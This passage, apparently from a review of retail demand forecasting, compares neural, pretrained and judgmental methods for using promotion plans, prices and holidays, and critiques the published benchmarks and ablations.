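To find good matches, the network learns a description of each week from simple indicators of holidays and promotions. Earlier models in the series used hand-defined distances to these events. The same week before Christmas can have different descriptions for two products if only one is on promotion.

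Eisenach and colleagues tested the model on about two million products in Amazon's American store, again up to 52 weeks ahead. Its overall quantile loss was 2.3% lower than MQ-CNN's at the median and 5.5% lower at the 0.9 quantile. The gains at the 0.9 quantile reached 33% for one seasonal peak and 24.9% for one type of promotion, and the gains at the median for both were about 13%. Both models had the plan, so a better match to past events accounts for much of the difference. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' results, in which regressions beat the base-lift rule in promoted weeks with the same plan.

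### Keeping a peak out of the weeks that follow

MQTransformer's forecasts tended to stay too high after a peak. Like recursive models, direct models can have this problem, because the encoder includes the recent peak in its summary of the past.

*SPADE Split Peak Attention DEcomposition* (Wolff, Olivares and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by separating peaks from other sales. The model uses records of promotions and holidays to find past peaks, and replaces sales in those periods with the last value before the peak. Weekly coffee sales of 90, 90, 180 and 90 jars become 90 in every week. The encoder works only with this flattened history. A separate attention module uses past peaks to estimate the extra sales in each planned peak, and the model adds these to the forecast from the flattened history.

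Like the simple rule, Base-lift separates a baseline from an uplift. The main difference is that the network can learn uplifts from many products and promotions, while the rule reuses the uplift from the last promotion.

The researchers tested SPADE on hundreds of millions of series, with 2023 as the test year. These are the reductions in quantile loss compared with MQTransformer:

| Forecast period | Median | 0.9 quantile |
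|---|---|---|
| All weeks | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Peaks | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| After peaks, most affected products | 30% | 23% |

The last row covers only the products with the worst problem. Across all products, the loss after peaks fell by 4.5%.

SPADE may not be as good at forecasting the dip in sales after a promotion. Its equations add the promotional part only during peaks, so any dip has to come from the baseline, which the encoder forms from a history without the peak. The model can stop a promotion from raising the next week's forecast, but it has no obvious way to lower that forecast to account for shoppers having stocked up.

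Iyer and Dabbeeru tried a simpler remedy. When training their world model, they counted errors in the periods after a promotion three or six times as much as errors elsewhere. With either weight, the overall error fell in only two of six comparisons.

### Separate channels for known and unknown inputs

The Temporal Fusion Transformer processes static covariates, past inputs and known future covariates separately. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* argues that earlier networks either assumed that every input was known in advance or neglected static information.

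Each channel has a variable selection network, which decides how much of each input to pass on. It first converts every input $j$ into a list of numbers $\xi_{j,t}$. It then calculates weights $v_{j,t}$ that are positive and add up to one, and passes on the weighted sum

$$\sum_j v_{j,t}\,\xi_{j,t}.$$

The weights for past and future inputs can change from day to day and between products. For example, the network could give the promotion flag a large weight for soft drinks and a small one for salt. A recurrent encoder then processes the past inputs, a recurrent decoder processes the future inputs, and an attention layer connects distant days.

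Unlike MQ-RNN, this model forecasts each day using the plan only up to that day. A price cut on coffee planned for week 3 therefore cannot lower the forecast for week 2, even if shoppers put off buying because they expect the cut. A forecaster could get round this by adding a countdown to the next promotion as an input, like the event counters the Rossmann winner used.

The researchers tested the model on Favorita's data, using 90 days of history to forecast the logarithm of sales 30 days ahead. Its loss at the median was 0.354, compared with 0.379 for MQ-RNN. Among the inputs known in advance, national holidays had the largest median weight (0.22), followed by promotions (0.17), the month (0.16) and local holidays (0.15). Among the past inputs, sales had a weight of 0.32 and promotions only 0.08.

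These weights show how the trained network mixes its inputs, not how much each input adds to accuracy. Because the weights must add up to one, one input in every channel gets the largest weight even if none of them improves the forecast. The past and future weights for promotions are also not directly comparable, because only the past channel contains sales.

One of the known-future inputs, with a weight of about 0.1, was a flag for whether the data contained a record for that day. If a record was missing because the product had not sold, no retailer could have known this in advance. The model's accuracy on Favorita may therefore depend partly on information from the period it was forecasting.

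The researchers also removed parts of the network one at a time. Replacing the variable selection with fixed weights raised the loss at the 0.9 quantile by about 4% on average across four data sets, only one of which was retail. The network still had all the inputs, so this increase measures the benefit of selecting among them.

Eisenach and colleagues later reported a median loss of 0.256 for MQTransformer on the same Favorita task, 28% lower than the Temporal Fusion Transformer's. They describe this as a 38% improvement, but 38% is how far the older model's loss was above the new one's. MQTransformer was also trained on about 20 million samples, compared with 450,000 for the older model. When trained on only 450,000, MQTransformer had a loss of 0.265, so the extra data explain little of the gap.

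### Systems in use at retailers

Retailers' own reports cover far more products than public data sets do, and they show how models perform with short sales histories, clearances and stockouts. But a company usually replaces its whole forecasting system at once, so it can report that the new one is more accurate without finding out how much of the gain came from using promotions, prices or calendar events.

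Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, has used versions of an attention-based network since 2019 to help set discounts. In the model that *Deep Learning based Forecasting* describes, future discounts skip the encoder and main decoder and enter at the final layer. This layer takes the forecast demand at full price and adds an uplift that can only rise as the discount increases. The uplift follows seven straight-line segments, one for each ten percentage points of discount up to 70%.

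Suppose demand at full price is 100 units, and the first three segments add 10, 20 and 40 units. A 25% discount covers the first two segments and half of the third, so the forecast is 100 + 10 + 20 + 20 = 150 units.

Without this restriction, the network could learn that a discount reduces demand, for example because the retailer had discounted articles that were selling badly. Like Ma and Fildes's limits on regression coefficients, the restriction prevents the network from estimating an effect in the wrong direction, but the estimate can still be too large or too small.

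To simplify price-setting, the researchers kept the forecasts for different future weeks independent, so a planned discount in week 1 can't lower the forecast for week 2. The discount curve also has the same shape in every future week, although its overall height can change.

The network forecasts demand at 15 discount levels for up to a million articles in 14 countries over 26 weeks, which makes about 5.5 billion forecasts. Another program then uses these forecasts to choose the discounts, so the promotion plan is set after forecasting rather than used as an input.

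Zalando compared one-week-ahead forecasts for textile articles in Germany over ten weeks of 2022. The error measure is a root mean squared error that gives more weight to expensive articles:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Repeating last week's demand | 0.603 |
| DeepAR, a recurrent network | 0.593 |
| LightGBM | 0.489 |
| Zalando's network | 0.449 |

During the end-of-season sale, the error from repeating last week's demand rose to 0.877, while the network's was 0.491. This gap is consistent with the discount inputs helping most when prices change. But it may also arise because last week's demand is an especially poor predictor at the start and end of a sale, and Zalando did not test the network without discounts.

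Zalando still used the model in 2026, though in a narrower role. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) says that the company bases its weekly forecasts outside sales events on the model, which suggests that the company forecasts sales events another way.

Zalando's network had an error 8% below LightGBM's, but networks don't always do better than trees when prices change. In Iyer and Dabbeeru's tests, LightGBM was clearly more accurate than the world model in price-cut weeks for all six Dominick's categories, and on heavily promoted products in six of nine data sets. The amount of training data may be one reason. The Zalando network's error fell steadily for two of the three dates tested as the researchers added more articles to the training set, and a single supermarket category has far fewer products to learn from.

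In *Anchored FLoE* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues at Amazon describe a system that averages the forecasts of the pretrained model Chronos-2 and a small Temporal Fusion Transformer trained on the company's own data. Both models receive promotions, price changes and holidays as inputs. The system then limits the average according to what similar products sold at similar discounts.

It sets the limits by grouping past sales into discount ranges, such as 10% to 20%. The lower limit lies between the 10th and 30th percentiles of sales in each range, and the upper limit between the 65th and 90th. The limits are wider when observations are few or erratic. Neither limit may fall as the discount gets deeper.

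For the coffee, suppose the four percentiles at a 15% discount are 120, 150, 190 and 240 jars. If the confidence score, which runs from zero to one, is 0.5, the lower limit is 135, halfway between 120 and 150, and the upper limit is 215, halfway between 190 and 240. The system would cut a forecast of 300 jars to 215.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 5,000 products in ten markets, up to 26 weeks ahead and from 19 starting dates. These are the sales-weighted percentage errors:

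| System | Error |
|---|---|
| Existing linear model | 37.4% |
| Existing linear model with the limits | 31.9% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer alone | 31.6% |
| Chronos-2 alone | 31.0% |
| Average of the two, with the limits | 27.3% |

Adding the limits, a simple check against past sales at the same discount, reduced the old model's error by 5.5 percentage points, more than half of the complete system's 10.1-point reduction. The limits therefore helped about as much as replacing the old model with either network.

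The old model already responded to price cuts, sometimes too strongly. When Amazon deeply discounted one product to clear it at the end of its life, the old model predicted a huge jump in sales. Its forecasts were 271% too high overall, and the new system reduced this to 4%. Accurate information about the planned discount had made the old forecast worse because the model treated the clearance like an ordinary promotion.

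The comparison does not include a version of the system without promotions or prices, so the 10-point gain combines the effect of using those inputs better with the effects of everything else that changed.

### Removing one input at a time

An ablation that removes one input and measures the loss of accuracy would separate these effects. Published ablations of networks for retail mostly remove parts of the network, not inputs. None of the papers on the Amazon, Google or Zalando models compares a network given only past promotions with the same network given both past and future promotions.

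Public data sets rarely record when a retailer fixed its plans. *Hopformer* (2026) uses only past values of the promotions in Rossmann's and Favorita's data, and excludes holiday schedules without a confirmed publication date. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, by contrast, treats Favorita's promotions as known in advance. Two networks tested on Favorita's data may therefore have received quite different information.

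Glib Kechyn also withheld future promotions in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, which used 174,685 Favorita series. The network received 90 days of past sales and forecast the next 16 days. Adding past promotion status reduced its error by about 0.6%. Kechyn used the same 16 days to choose the best of 60 training rounds and to score the network, so part of such a small difference could be chance.

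Kechyn also compared how strongly inputs from promoted and unpromoted days influenced the forecast in 40 series that were on promotion on 15% to 85% of days. The influence was almost equal in the median series, with a ratio of 1.02, but promoted days had more than twice as much influence in about a fifth of the series. These figures only describe how the network used past promotions. Sales in the other four-fifths could still respond to a future promotion, and knowing about it could still improve the forecast.

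*CEDAR* (2026) reports an ablation of holiday information. Removing holiday keywords from this demand forecasting model had the following effects:

| Forecast | Rise in mean squared error | Rise in mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Next 10 weeks from the past 5 | 9% | 28% |
| Next 5 weeks from the past 10 | 17% | 8% |

Which forecast lost more accuracy depends on which of the two measures is used, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect may also be larger than in most retail models, because the network's input covers at most ten weeks of sales. That input doesn't include the same holiday a year earlier, and the keywords may be substituting for the missing seasonal history.

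The largest recent test comes from JD, a Chinese online retailer. In *TimeHF 2.0*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a new network alongside the company's original one for 200,000 products between January and September 2026. They used the campaign schedules and weather forecasts available when they made each sales forecast. This avoids a weakness of most public tests, which assume that the retailer knew exactly what would happen.

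The network receives campaign schedules, weather forecasts and past page views as ordinary covariates. It also accepts written descriptions of plans, such as when a campaign will build up and when it will end. For sales at individual distribution centres, these are the improvements in accuracy over the original network, with accuracy defined as one minus the WMAPE:

| Version | Daily sales | Total over a planning period |
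|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 19.4% | 19.0% |
| Without the ordinary covariates | 17.3% | 16.0% |
| Without sales from other regions | 17.9% | 17.0% |
| Without written descriptions | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Removing the ordinary covariates reduced accuracy more than any other removal, especially for totals over a planning period. Totals over longer periods may benefit more from these covariates because daily noise partly cancels out while the effect of a campaign adds up.

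JD does not disclose the original network's accuracy, so readers cannot calculate how much the error itself changed. If the original network's WMAPE was 50%, removing the covariates would have raised the new network's daily error from 40.3% to 41.3%, a relative increase of less than 3%. If it was 30%, the error would have risen from 16.4% to 17.9%, a relative increase of 9%.

Even this test doesn't isolate the effect of the promotion plan. Removing the ordinary covariates took out past and future values of the weather and page views as well as the campaign schedules. The network also kept the written descriptions, which could still give it some information about coming campaigns. The test probably understates how much the plan contributed to the network's accuracy.

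Tests that change only the future plan are even rarer. Iyer and Dabbeeru ran one by blanking out the plan at forecast time. They did not retrain their models without it, so the increases in error probably overstate what the plan adds.

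## Pretrained forecasting models with and without covariates

Researchers can measure what a promotion plan adds to a pretrained model's accuracy by running the model twice on the same products, with and without the plan, and comparing the errors. A network trained on one retailer's data has to be trained again without the plan to make the same comparison. Such tests of pretrained models are recent because most early ones could not use a plan.

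### Why early models used only past sales

A model that a retailer trains for itself has a fixed list of inputs, but a pretrained model has to work for users whose inputs differ. One retailer may record a single promotion flag, and another a dozen prices and types of event. As *Chronos-2* explains, nobody knows in advance how a new task's inputs will affect its target, so the model has to infer this from the history it receives.

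Suitable training data were also scarce. Meyer and colleagues trained their model, t0, partly on a public collection of 89 real data sets. Some of the series have covariates known only for the past, but none have covariates known for the forecast period.

Moirai (2024) was an early exception that accepted covariates, placing them end to end with the target in one long sequence. Eight covariates make the sequence nine times as long, which takes 81 times as much memory because memory use grows with the square of the length. According to *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasts under hypothetical plans, Moirai could use covariates only after further training on the user's data. Its successor, Moirai-2.0, went back to forecasting each series from its own past.

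### Running a regression alongside the model

Google's TimesFM also used only the history of a single series up to version 2.5, as Jain and Sen (2026), in *TimesFM-3*, explain. Users of that version can add a plan through XReg, an optional layer that fits a linear regression outside the pretrained model. In its usual form, the layer estimates the effect $\hat\beta$ of the covariates on past sales and subtracts it:

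$$r_t = y_t - \hat\beta z_t, \qquad \hat y_{T+h} = \hat r_{T+h} + \hat\beta z_{T+h}.$$

TimesFM forecasts the remainder $r$, and the layer then adds the effect of the planned covariates. For the jar of coffee, the regression estimates that a price cut adds 90 jars. Subtracting 90 from each promoted week leaves a flat series of 90 jars a week, which TimesFM extends over the next four weeks. The layer then adds 90 back in week 3, when a price cut is planned, for a forecast of 180 jars that week.

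The pretrained model learns nothing about promotions this way. *Time series Foundation Models based on Physics-Informed Synthetic Histories for Cold-Start Photovoltaic* (2026) points out that such a system can represent only effects that the regression can express. If normal coffee sales fall to 45 jars in summer, the regression still adds 90 for a price cut, even if the promotion doubles sales and should therefore add only 45.

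Chronos-Bolt, Amazon's predecessor to Chronos-2, also needs an external regression to use covariates. According to AutoGluon's *Forecasting with Chronos-2*, this regression captures effects within each period but not effects across time, such as a dip in sales after a promotion.

### Treating each date as a row

TabPFN-TS treats forecasting as filling in a table. Each week is a row, as with LightGBM, but TabPFN-TS takes the whole table as input and predicts the missing sales without any fitting. Its training data were all synthetic. *CovNovBench* (2026) describes the same procedure for a similar model, TabICL-v2, which receives the past covariates and sales first and then the future covariates.

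TabPFN-TS can use a planned price but not a past-only covariate such as footfall, whose cells in such a table are empty in every future row. Its results on the fev-bench benchmark reflect this. *TiRex-2* (Podest, Pichler and colleagues, 2026) compares it with TiRex, a pretrained model that uses no covariates. TabPFN-TS had a higher skill score than TiRex on the 18 tasks with only known-future covariates (47.1 against 42.7), but a lower one on the 12 tasks whose covariates were all past-only (36.8 against 40.6).

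In a table, only the date columns show the order of the rows. ApolloPFN, the model in *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*, keeps the table but changes the network and its synthetic training data to account for time order. TabPFN-TS is also slow, with a median running time on fev-bench of 305 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for Chronos-2.

### How Chronos-2 uses a plan

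Chronos-2, which Amazon released in October 2025, handles the covariates inside the pretrained model. For the coffee, the manager might supply past sales, a flag for price cuts and footfall. The model adds the four future weeks to each series:

| Input | Past weeks | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jars sold | Recorded | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Price cut | Recorded | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
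| Footfall | Recorded | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

Each series also has a mask, a row of ones and zeros that marks which values are present. The model uses the mask to distinguish known-future covariates from past-only ones. For a categorical covariate, such as the type of promotion, Chronos-2 replaces each category with a number based on past sales in that category.

The next step puts all the series on a similar scale. From each value $v$, the model subtracts the series' past mean $\mu$, divides by its past standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a function that compresses extreme values:

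$$\tilde v = \sinh^{-1}\!\left(\frac{v-\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

Suppose a shop sells 90 jars of coffee in a normal week and 180 in the one week in nine when it cuts the price. Sales then have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 28.3. A flag that is 1 in price-cut weeks and 0 in other weeks has a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.31. If we scale each series by subtracting its mean, dividing by its standard deviation and taking the inverse hyperbolic sine, normal weeks become −0.35 and price-cut weeks become 1.76 in both. The scaled series are identical in this simple example, so a model only has to copy the planned flag to forecast sales well.

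Chronos-2 then cuts each series into patches of 16 periods and converts each patch into a list of numbers. It processes these lists with two alternating kinds of attention layer. Time attention combines patches from different dates within one series, while group attention combines patches from different series at the same date. Group attention therefore lets the future patch for sales use information from the future patch for price cuts.

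The user controls which series can exchange information by giving each a group number. Coffee sales, price cuts and footfall might all be in group 1, and the series for tea in group 2. Memory use grows only in proportion to the number of series, unlike in Moirai, which puts them all in a single long sequence.

The last layer produces 21 quantiles, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each future week and reverses the scaling. If the scaled median for week 3 is 1.76, the forecast is 100 + 28.3 × sinh(1.76), or 180 jars.

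Amazon's researchers trained Chronos-2 to use covariates entirely on synthetic data. They generated separate series with various trends and seasonal patterns, then imposed dependencies between them. Some dependencies act at the same time step, for example when one series rises whenever another does. In others, one series follows another after a delay. The researchers randomly chose some series as known-future covariates and scored the model only on the rest. Chronos-2 therefore had no examples of real promotions to learn from, and has to estimate the uplift for coffee from the coffee's own history or from other series in its group.

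### The same model with covariates ignored

Of the 100 tasks in fev-bench, 42 have covariates that change over time. Amazon's researchers ran Chronos-2 on these tasks once with the covariates and once without them, forecasting each series separately. A poster summarising *Chronos-2* gives skill scores of 47.0 with covariates and 39.9 without. Using covariates therefore cut the loss from 60.1% to 53.0% of the seasonal naive forecast's, a reduction of 12%.

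But the second run also put all the series in a batch into one group, so the coffee forecast could draw on the sales and promotions of tea. This sharing improves forecasts even without covariates, as Chronos-2's gains on tasks with a single target and no covariates show, so some of the 12% may come from sharing. A run that used covariates but kept each product in its own group would separate the two effects, but the published comparison includes only a run with neither covariates nor sharing and a run with both.

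Meyer and colleagues avoid this problem by running t0-alpha, the smaller of their two models, with and without covariates and changing nothing else. Combining the scores for the 30 tasks with known-future covariates and the 12 with only past-only ones gives 35.6 without covariates and 41.0 with them, an 8% lower loss. The two runs were identical on the other 58 tasks, which have no covariates. If covariates help Chronos-2 about as much, they explain most of its 12% gain, but the two models may differ in how well they use covariates.

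On the benchmark's 17 retail tasks with covariates, too, *Chronos-2* reports a substantial improvement over the run that ignored them, with TabPFN-TS second among the models it compares. The paper's retail example is the task with the largest gain, forecasting weekly sales at Rossmann's drugstores 13 weeks ahead. For one store, the forecast without covariates is almost flat and has a wide range of uncertainty, while the forecast with them follows the rises and falls in actual sales.

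The covariates for Rossmann included promotions, holidays and whether each store was open. When Meyer and colleagues gave t0-alpha the same kinds of information for daily sales, its loss fell by 43%. Part of this gain probably comes from knowing when stores were closed, since a closed store sells nothing, but the test doesn't separate the effect of closures from that of promotions.

### Newer models and the fev-bench ranking

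COSMIC, another model from 2025, accepts both past-only and known-future covariates, but its memory use grows with the square of their number, as Moirai's did. It scored 39.0 on all of fev-bench, almost the same as Chronos-Bolt, which ignores covariates. Accepting known-future covariates is evidently not enough to make a pretrained model accurate.

Hitachi's *CITRAS-FM* (2026) has 7 million parameters, compared with Chronos-2's 120 million. Its developers created training covariates by splitting real series into components and using these as separate inputs. The model takes less than a tenth of a second per forecast on an ordinary processor.

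TiRex-2, which Podest and colleagues developed, processes past sales only forwards in time but processes planned promotions, prices and calendar events in both directions. At each patch, a block of consecutive time steps, the model forecasts the next patch, so information about a coming promotion has to be passed backwards. When the researchers trained a version that processed everything forwards, its skill score on the 30 tasks with known-future covariates was 4.6 points lower. TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, solves the same problem by attaching future patches of the planned covariates to each current patch.

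These models also block or limit the influence of sales on the covariates' internal representations. Otherwise, future sales could leak into the forecast during training through the representations of the planned covariates. TiRex-2 blocks this influence completely, and removing the block lowered its score by 8 points on the same 30 tasks.

The table shows skill scores from a September 2026 comparison by Meyer and colleagues. The scores for the 58 tasks can be calculated from the other two columns.

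| Model | All 100 tasks | 58 without covariates | 42 with covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 48.7 | 49.1 | 48.2 |
| Chronos-2 | 47.3 | 47.5 | 47.0 |
| t0-beta | 46.7 | 47.1 | 46.2 |
| TiRex-2 | 45.5 | 46.0 | 44.8 |
| TiRex | 42.6 | 45.3 | 38.7 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 42.2 | 45.4 | 37.4 |
| TabPFN-TS | 41.5 | 40.8 | 42.5 |
| CITRAS-FM | 41.2 | 42.7 | 39.0 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 38.9 | 41.0 | 35.9 |

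Among single models used without further training, TimesFM-3 ranks first and Chronos-2 second. TimesFM-3's lead over Chronos-2 is slightly larger on tasks without covariates, so the lead doesn't seem to come from better use of covariates. Jain and Sen also report that TimesFM-3 matches or beats its competitors even without using covariates or other series.

Comparing each model with its predecessor shows the value of covariates more clearly. TiRex-2 beats TiRex by less than one point on tasks without covariates and by six on tasks with them. TimesFM-3 beats TimesFM-2.5 by about four points without covariates and eleven with them. The newer models also have other improvements, but those should help on both kinds of task.

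A further experiment with TiRex-2 comes closer to measuring the benefit of knowing covariates in advance. Removing the known-future covariates lowered its score on the 30 tasks that have them from 45.2 to 38.6, so including them reduces the loss by about 11%. Meyer and colleagues found a similar reduction of 10% for t0-alpha on the same tasks. Without these covariates, TiRex-2 scores only slightly higher than the original TiRex, whose scores imply an average of about 37.9 on these tasks.

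### Where covariates add little

In tests by Meyer and colleagues, supplying known-future covariates reduced t0-alpha's loss by about 10% on average, but the effect varied widely across the 30 tasks. The loss increased on 11 tasks, by as much as 15% on an electricity series with weather data. The largest reduction they reported was 51%, for German electricity prices. This task and daily sales at Rossmann account for about 40% of the total improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale. The average reduction across the other 28 tasks was about 6.5%.

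Adding prices, events and SNAP days changed t0-alpha's loss on M5 by less than 2% in either direction for weekly and monthly sales. This agrees with Iyer and Dabbeeru's tests of TimesFM, in which the plan helped at Dominick's but not on M5. Walmart's few promotions explain the weak result on M5 better than a shared defect in these models would, because other types of models also gained little from M5's prices.

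Covariates lose much of their value if they are matched to the wrong times. In the German electricity task, the covariates are forecasts of demand and of wind and solar generation. When Meyer and colleagues shifted them by 16 hours, t0-alpha's loss roughly doubled. A retailer whose promotion records start a day late could have a similar problem with daily forecasts. Shuffling the covariates' values still gave a lower loss than dropping them, so part of the gain from adding covariates did not depend on their timing.

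A large number of weak covariates is another difficulty. Podest and colleagues created a target by adding up 128 independent series, scaling the total to a variance of 1 and adding noise with a variance of 0.09. They then gave the models some or all of the 128 series as known-future covariates:

| Covariates supplied | Best possible squared error | TiRex-2 | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
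| 16 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| 64 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 128 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Supplying all 128 covariates reduced Chronos-2's error by less than a tenth and TiRex-2's by about a quarter. The target is a simple sum, so an ordinary regression on the 2,048 past periods the models received would have an error of only about 0.10. This artificial case was chosen to suit regression, but it resembles forecasting a product's sales from the promotions of hundreds of other products, for which Ma and colleagues used the lasso. A retailer using Chronos-2 may get more accurate forecasts by supplying a few relevant promotions than by supplying them all.

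Dividing a promotion flag by its standard deviation puts its two values further apart when the promotion is rare. They are about 7 standard deviations apart if the promotion runs one week in fifty, compared with 2 if it runs every other week. TiRex-2 avoids this by leaving yes-or-no flags as zeros and ones, but the change made no measurable difference to accuracy on tasks with known-future covariates.

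### Test data and the choice of retail tasks

A pretrained model can have an unfair advantage if its training data include the sales it is tested on. This is a risk in retail because the Favorita and M5 datasets are public and widely used. If a model's developers declare that a task's data were in the training set, fev-bench replaces the model's result on that task with Chronos-Bolt's. For t0-alpha, this applies to eight tasks, including some from M5 and Favorita, and lowers its overall score from 42.9 to 42.2.

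The rule relies on developers to know and declare what data they trained on. Chronos-2 has no declared overlap with fev-bench, and its list of real training data contains no retailer's sales. Meyer and colleagues left all of the benchmark's data sets out of the training data for t0-beta. Podest and colleagues trained a separate version of TiRex-2 for fev-bench to avoid overlap. But they also used the benchmark to test their design choices, and the rule does not correct for choosing a design that happens to suit the test tasks.

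Overlap between training and test data affects a comparison of the same model with and without covariates less than it affects a ranking of different models, because both runs have the same advantage. But a model that has already trained on M5's sales may forecast unusually well from sales history alone, leaving less for the covariates to improve. Meyer and colleagues' scores with and without covariates appear to include t0-alpha's own forecasts for the overlapping tasks, so they may slightly understate the gain in retail.

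The choice of retail tasks probably matters more. Of the 17 tasks, six come from Favorita and four from Walmart. Favorita's data have a promotion flag but no prices, and Walmart runs few promotions. The other seven come from Rossmann, the online grocer Rohlik and a data set called Hermes. None comes from a chain like Dominick's, where promotions account for much of the sales and regressions gain a lot of accuracy from the promotion plan.

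Several tasks also use the same sales data. M5 appears in daily, weekly and monthly versions, and each has the same weight in the average as any other task. The 30,490 series in one M5 task therefore count as much as Rohlik's seven series of orders. Seven of the 17 tasks have only one test period, so an unusual month or quarter could strongly affect their results.

Four of the tasks with known-future covariates have horizons of 39 weeks or more, while retailers usually plan promotions only six to twelve weeks ahead. A model such as TiRex-2 can use a revised plan but has to recalculate the affected parts of the forecast each time.

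### Describing what an event usually does

A yes-or-no flag for Black Friday gives a model the date of the event, but not the size or duration of its effect. Chronos-2 has to estimate both from the history it receives, and two years of history contain only two examples of an annual event.

Alipour, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact-Driven Event Covariates for Time-Series Foundation Models*, replaced the flags with a description of how similar series responded to the event in earlier years. They worked at Amazon on daily financial transactions, not product sales. For each account, they estimated a baseline from days without events. They then measured how far actual transactions departed from that baseline between 14 days before each event and 30 days after, in units of the account's usual variation.

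The researchers summarised these responses by type of account and compressed each summary into 16 numbers. They trained a small network to give similar numbers to the same event in different years. To forecast the next Black Friday, they averaged the numbers from earlier ones and gave the averages to Chronos-2 as known-future covariates. In one version, the numbers appeared only on the day of the event, while in another they also appeared at set delays afterwards to allow for late payments.

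The test used 1,000 simulated accounts, and a second set of 1,000 new accounts with only 13 months of history. These are the WMAPEs for Chronos-2:

| Event inputs | First set of accounts | New accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 32.3% |
| Yes-or-no flags | 23.3% | 26.0% |
| Past impacts, on the event day | 23.1% | 24.6% |
| Past impacts, with delays | 22.7% | 25.0% |

Simple flags produced most of the improvement. They reduced the error by 19% for the first set, and the best description of past impacts reduced it by only a further 3%. The further reduction was 5% for the new accounts. This larger gain makes sense because an account with 13 months of history has had most annual events only once, while the descriptions draw on many other accounts.

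A third version used separate numbers for the periods before, during and after an event. Its median forecasts were hardly better than those made with flags, but its interval score, which penalises both wide ranges and outcomes outside them, was 18% lower. For a retailer deciding how much stock to hold, a better forecast range could matter more than a better median.

The simulation favours this method because it gives accounts of the same type similar responses to the same event. Real promotions vary more from year to year, as retailers change the discount or the products. Alipour and colleagues report similar improvements in tests on Amazon's data but give no figures. Users of the method would need to choose carefully which products to treat as similar, as they would with the limits in Amazon's Anchored FLoE system.

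### Chronos-2 at Decathlon

Decathlon, a sporting goods retailer, uses Chronos-2 to forecast weekly product sales in South East Asia and Latin America, and plans to extend it to its other supply regions. Each region has up to 25,000 products. In *How Decathlon runs demand forecasting at scale with Chronos-2*, Bruned, Giruzzi and colleagues describe a test on 39,000 products from 101 starting dates over almost two years. Without further training, Chronos-2 was at least as accurate as the company's existing model, which Decathlon retrained every week. Further training on Decathlon's sales reduced the error by several more percentage points.

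The company then introduced the retrained version in the two regions. The table compares its WMAPE with that of the previous forecasting tool:

| Region | Horizon | Previous tool | Chronos-2 | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South East Asia | 12 weeks | 39% | 28% | 28% |
| Latin America | 12 weeks | 53% | 38% | 28% |
| South East Asia | 52 weeks | 44% | 38% | 14% |
| Latin America | 52 weeks | 55% | 46% | 16% |

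Decathlon estimates that each percentage point cut from the 12-week WMAPE reduces stock by 0.3 days' worth of sales and raises sales by about 0.12%. At that rate, the improvement in South East Asia would reduce stock by about three days' worth of sales. Other pretrained models were more accurate for roughly 40% of products, and some that ranked higher on public benchmarks did worse on Decathlon's data.

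These results show that a pretrained model can work well for a large retailer, but they don't measure the value of covariates, because the model that Chronos-2 replaced already used them. Decathlon had used that model, a Temporal Fusion Transformer, since 2024. Bruned and colleagues include future prices and store numbers in their example code, but they list prices and weather among the inputs that Decathlon still intends to add. Planned price changes therefore probably contributed little or nothing to the 28% reduction in error.

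## Human and language-model forecasts given the promotion plan

In many companies, software forecasts each product from its past sales, and a planner then raises or lowers the figure to allow for promotions and other events left out of the software's forecast. Forecasters call this a judgemental adjustment. For the jar of coffee, the software forecasts 100 jars in each of the next four weeks. The planner sees the price cut in week 3, remembers that 180 jars sold during the last one, and changes that week's forecast to 180.

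Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, surveyed 149 forecasters, mostly in the United States. A quarter of their forecasts came from a statistical method alone, a quarter from judgement alone, and half from a combination of the two. A regression that includes promotions could replace much of this judgement, but it needs good records and staff who can maintain it.

### What company records show

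Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts, and the sales that followed, from four companies based in Britain: a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. Judgmental adjustments improved average accuracy at the three manufacturers but not at the retailer.

An earlier version of the study, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues' *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives the errors in more detail. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts, while the retailer changed about one in ten of its weekly ones. The table shows the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each miss by that period's actual sales and averages the results:

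| Adjustment | Number | Software forecast | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% |

The average gain across all the manufacturers' adjusted forecasts was 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin write that a ban on upward adjustments would have raised it to more than 20 points, but that figure is the average gain on the downward adjustments alone. Averaged over all the adjusted forecasts, the gain would have been about nine points.

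Such a ban would also throw away useful information about promotions. The manufacturers' upward adjustments lowered the *median* error from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of bad misses must have pushed up the mean. About a third of these adjustments were in the wrong direction, meaning that sales turned out lower than the software had forecast. After an adjustment in the wrong direction, 43% of upward adjustments in the next period were also in the wrong direction, so planners had not simply expected a real increase too early.

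The retailer's results look worse than they should because its planners were often estimating how much stock to hold, while the study scored their figures as estimates of likely sales. But if both numbers are called "the forecast", a colleague could easily mistake a stock level for expected sales.

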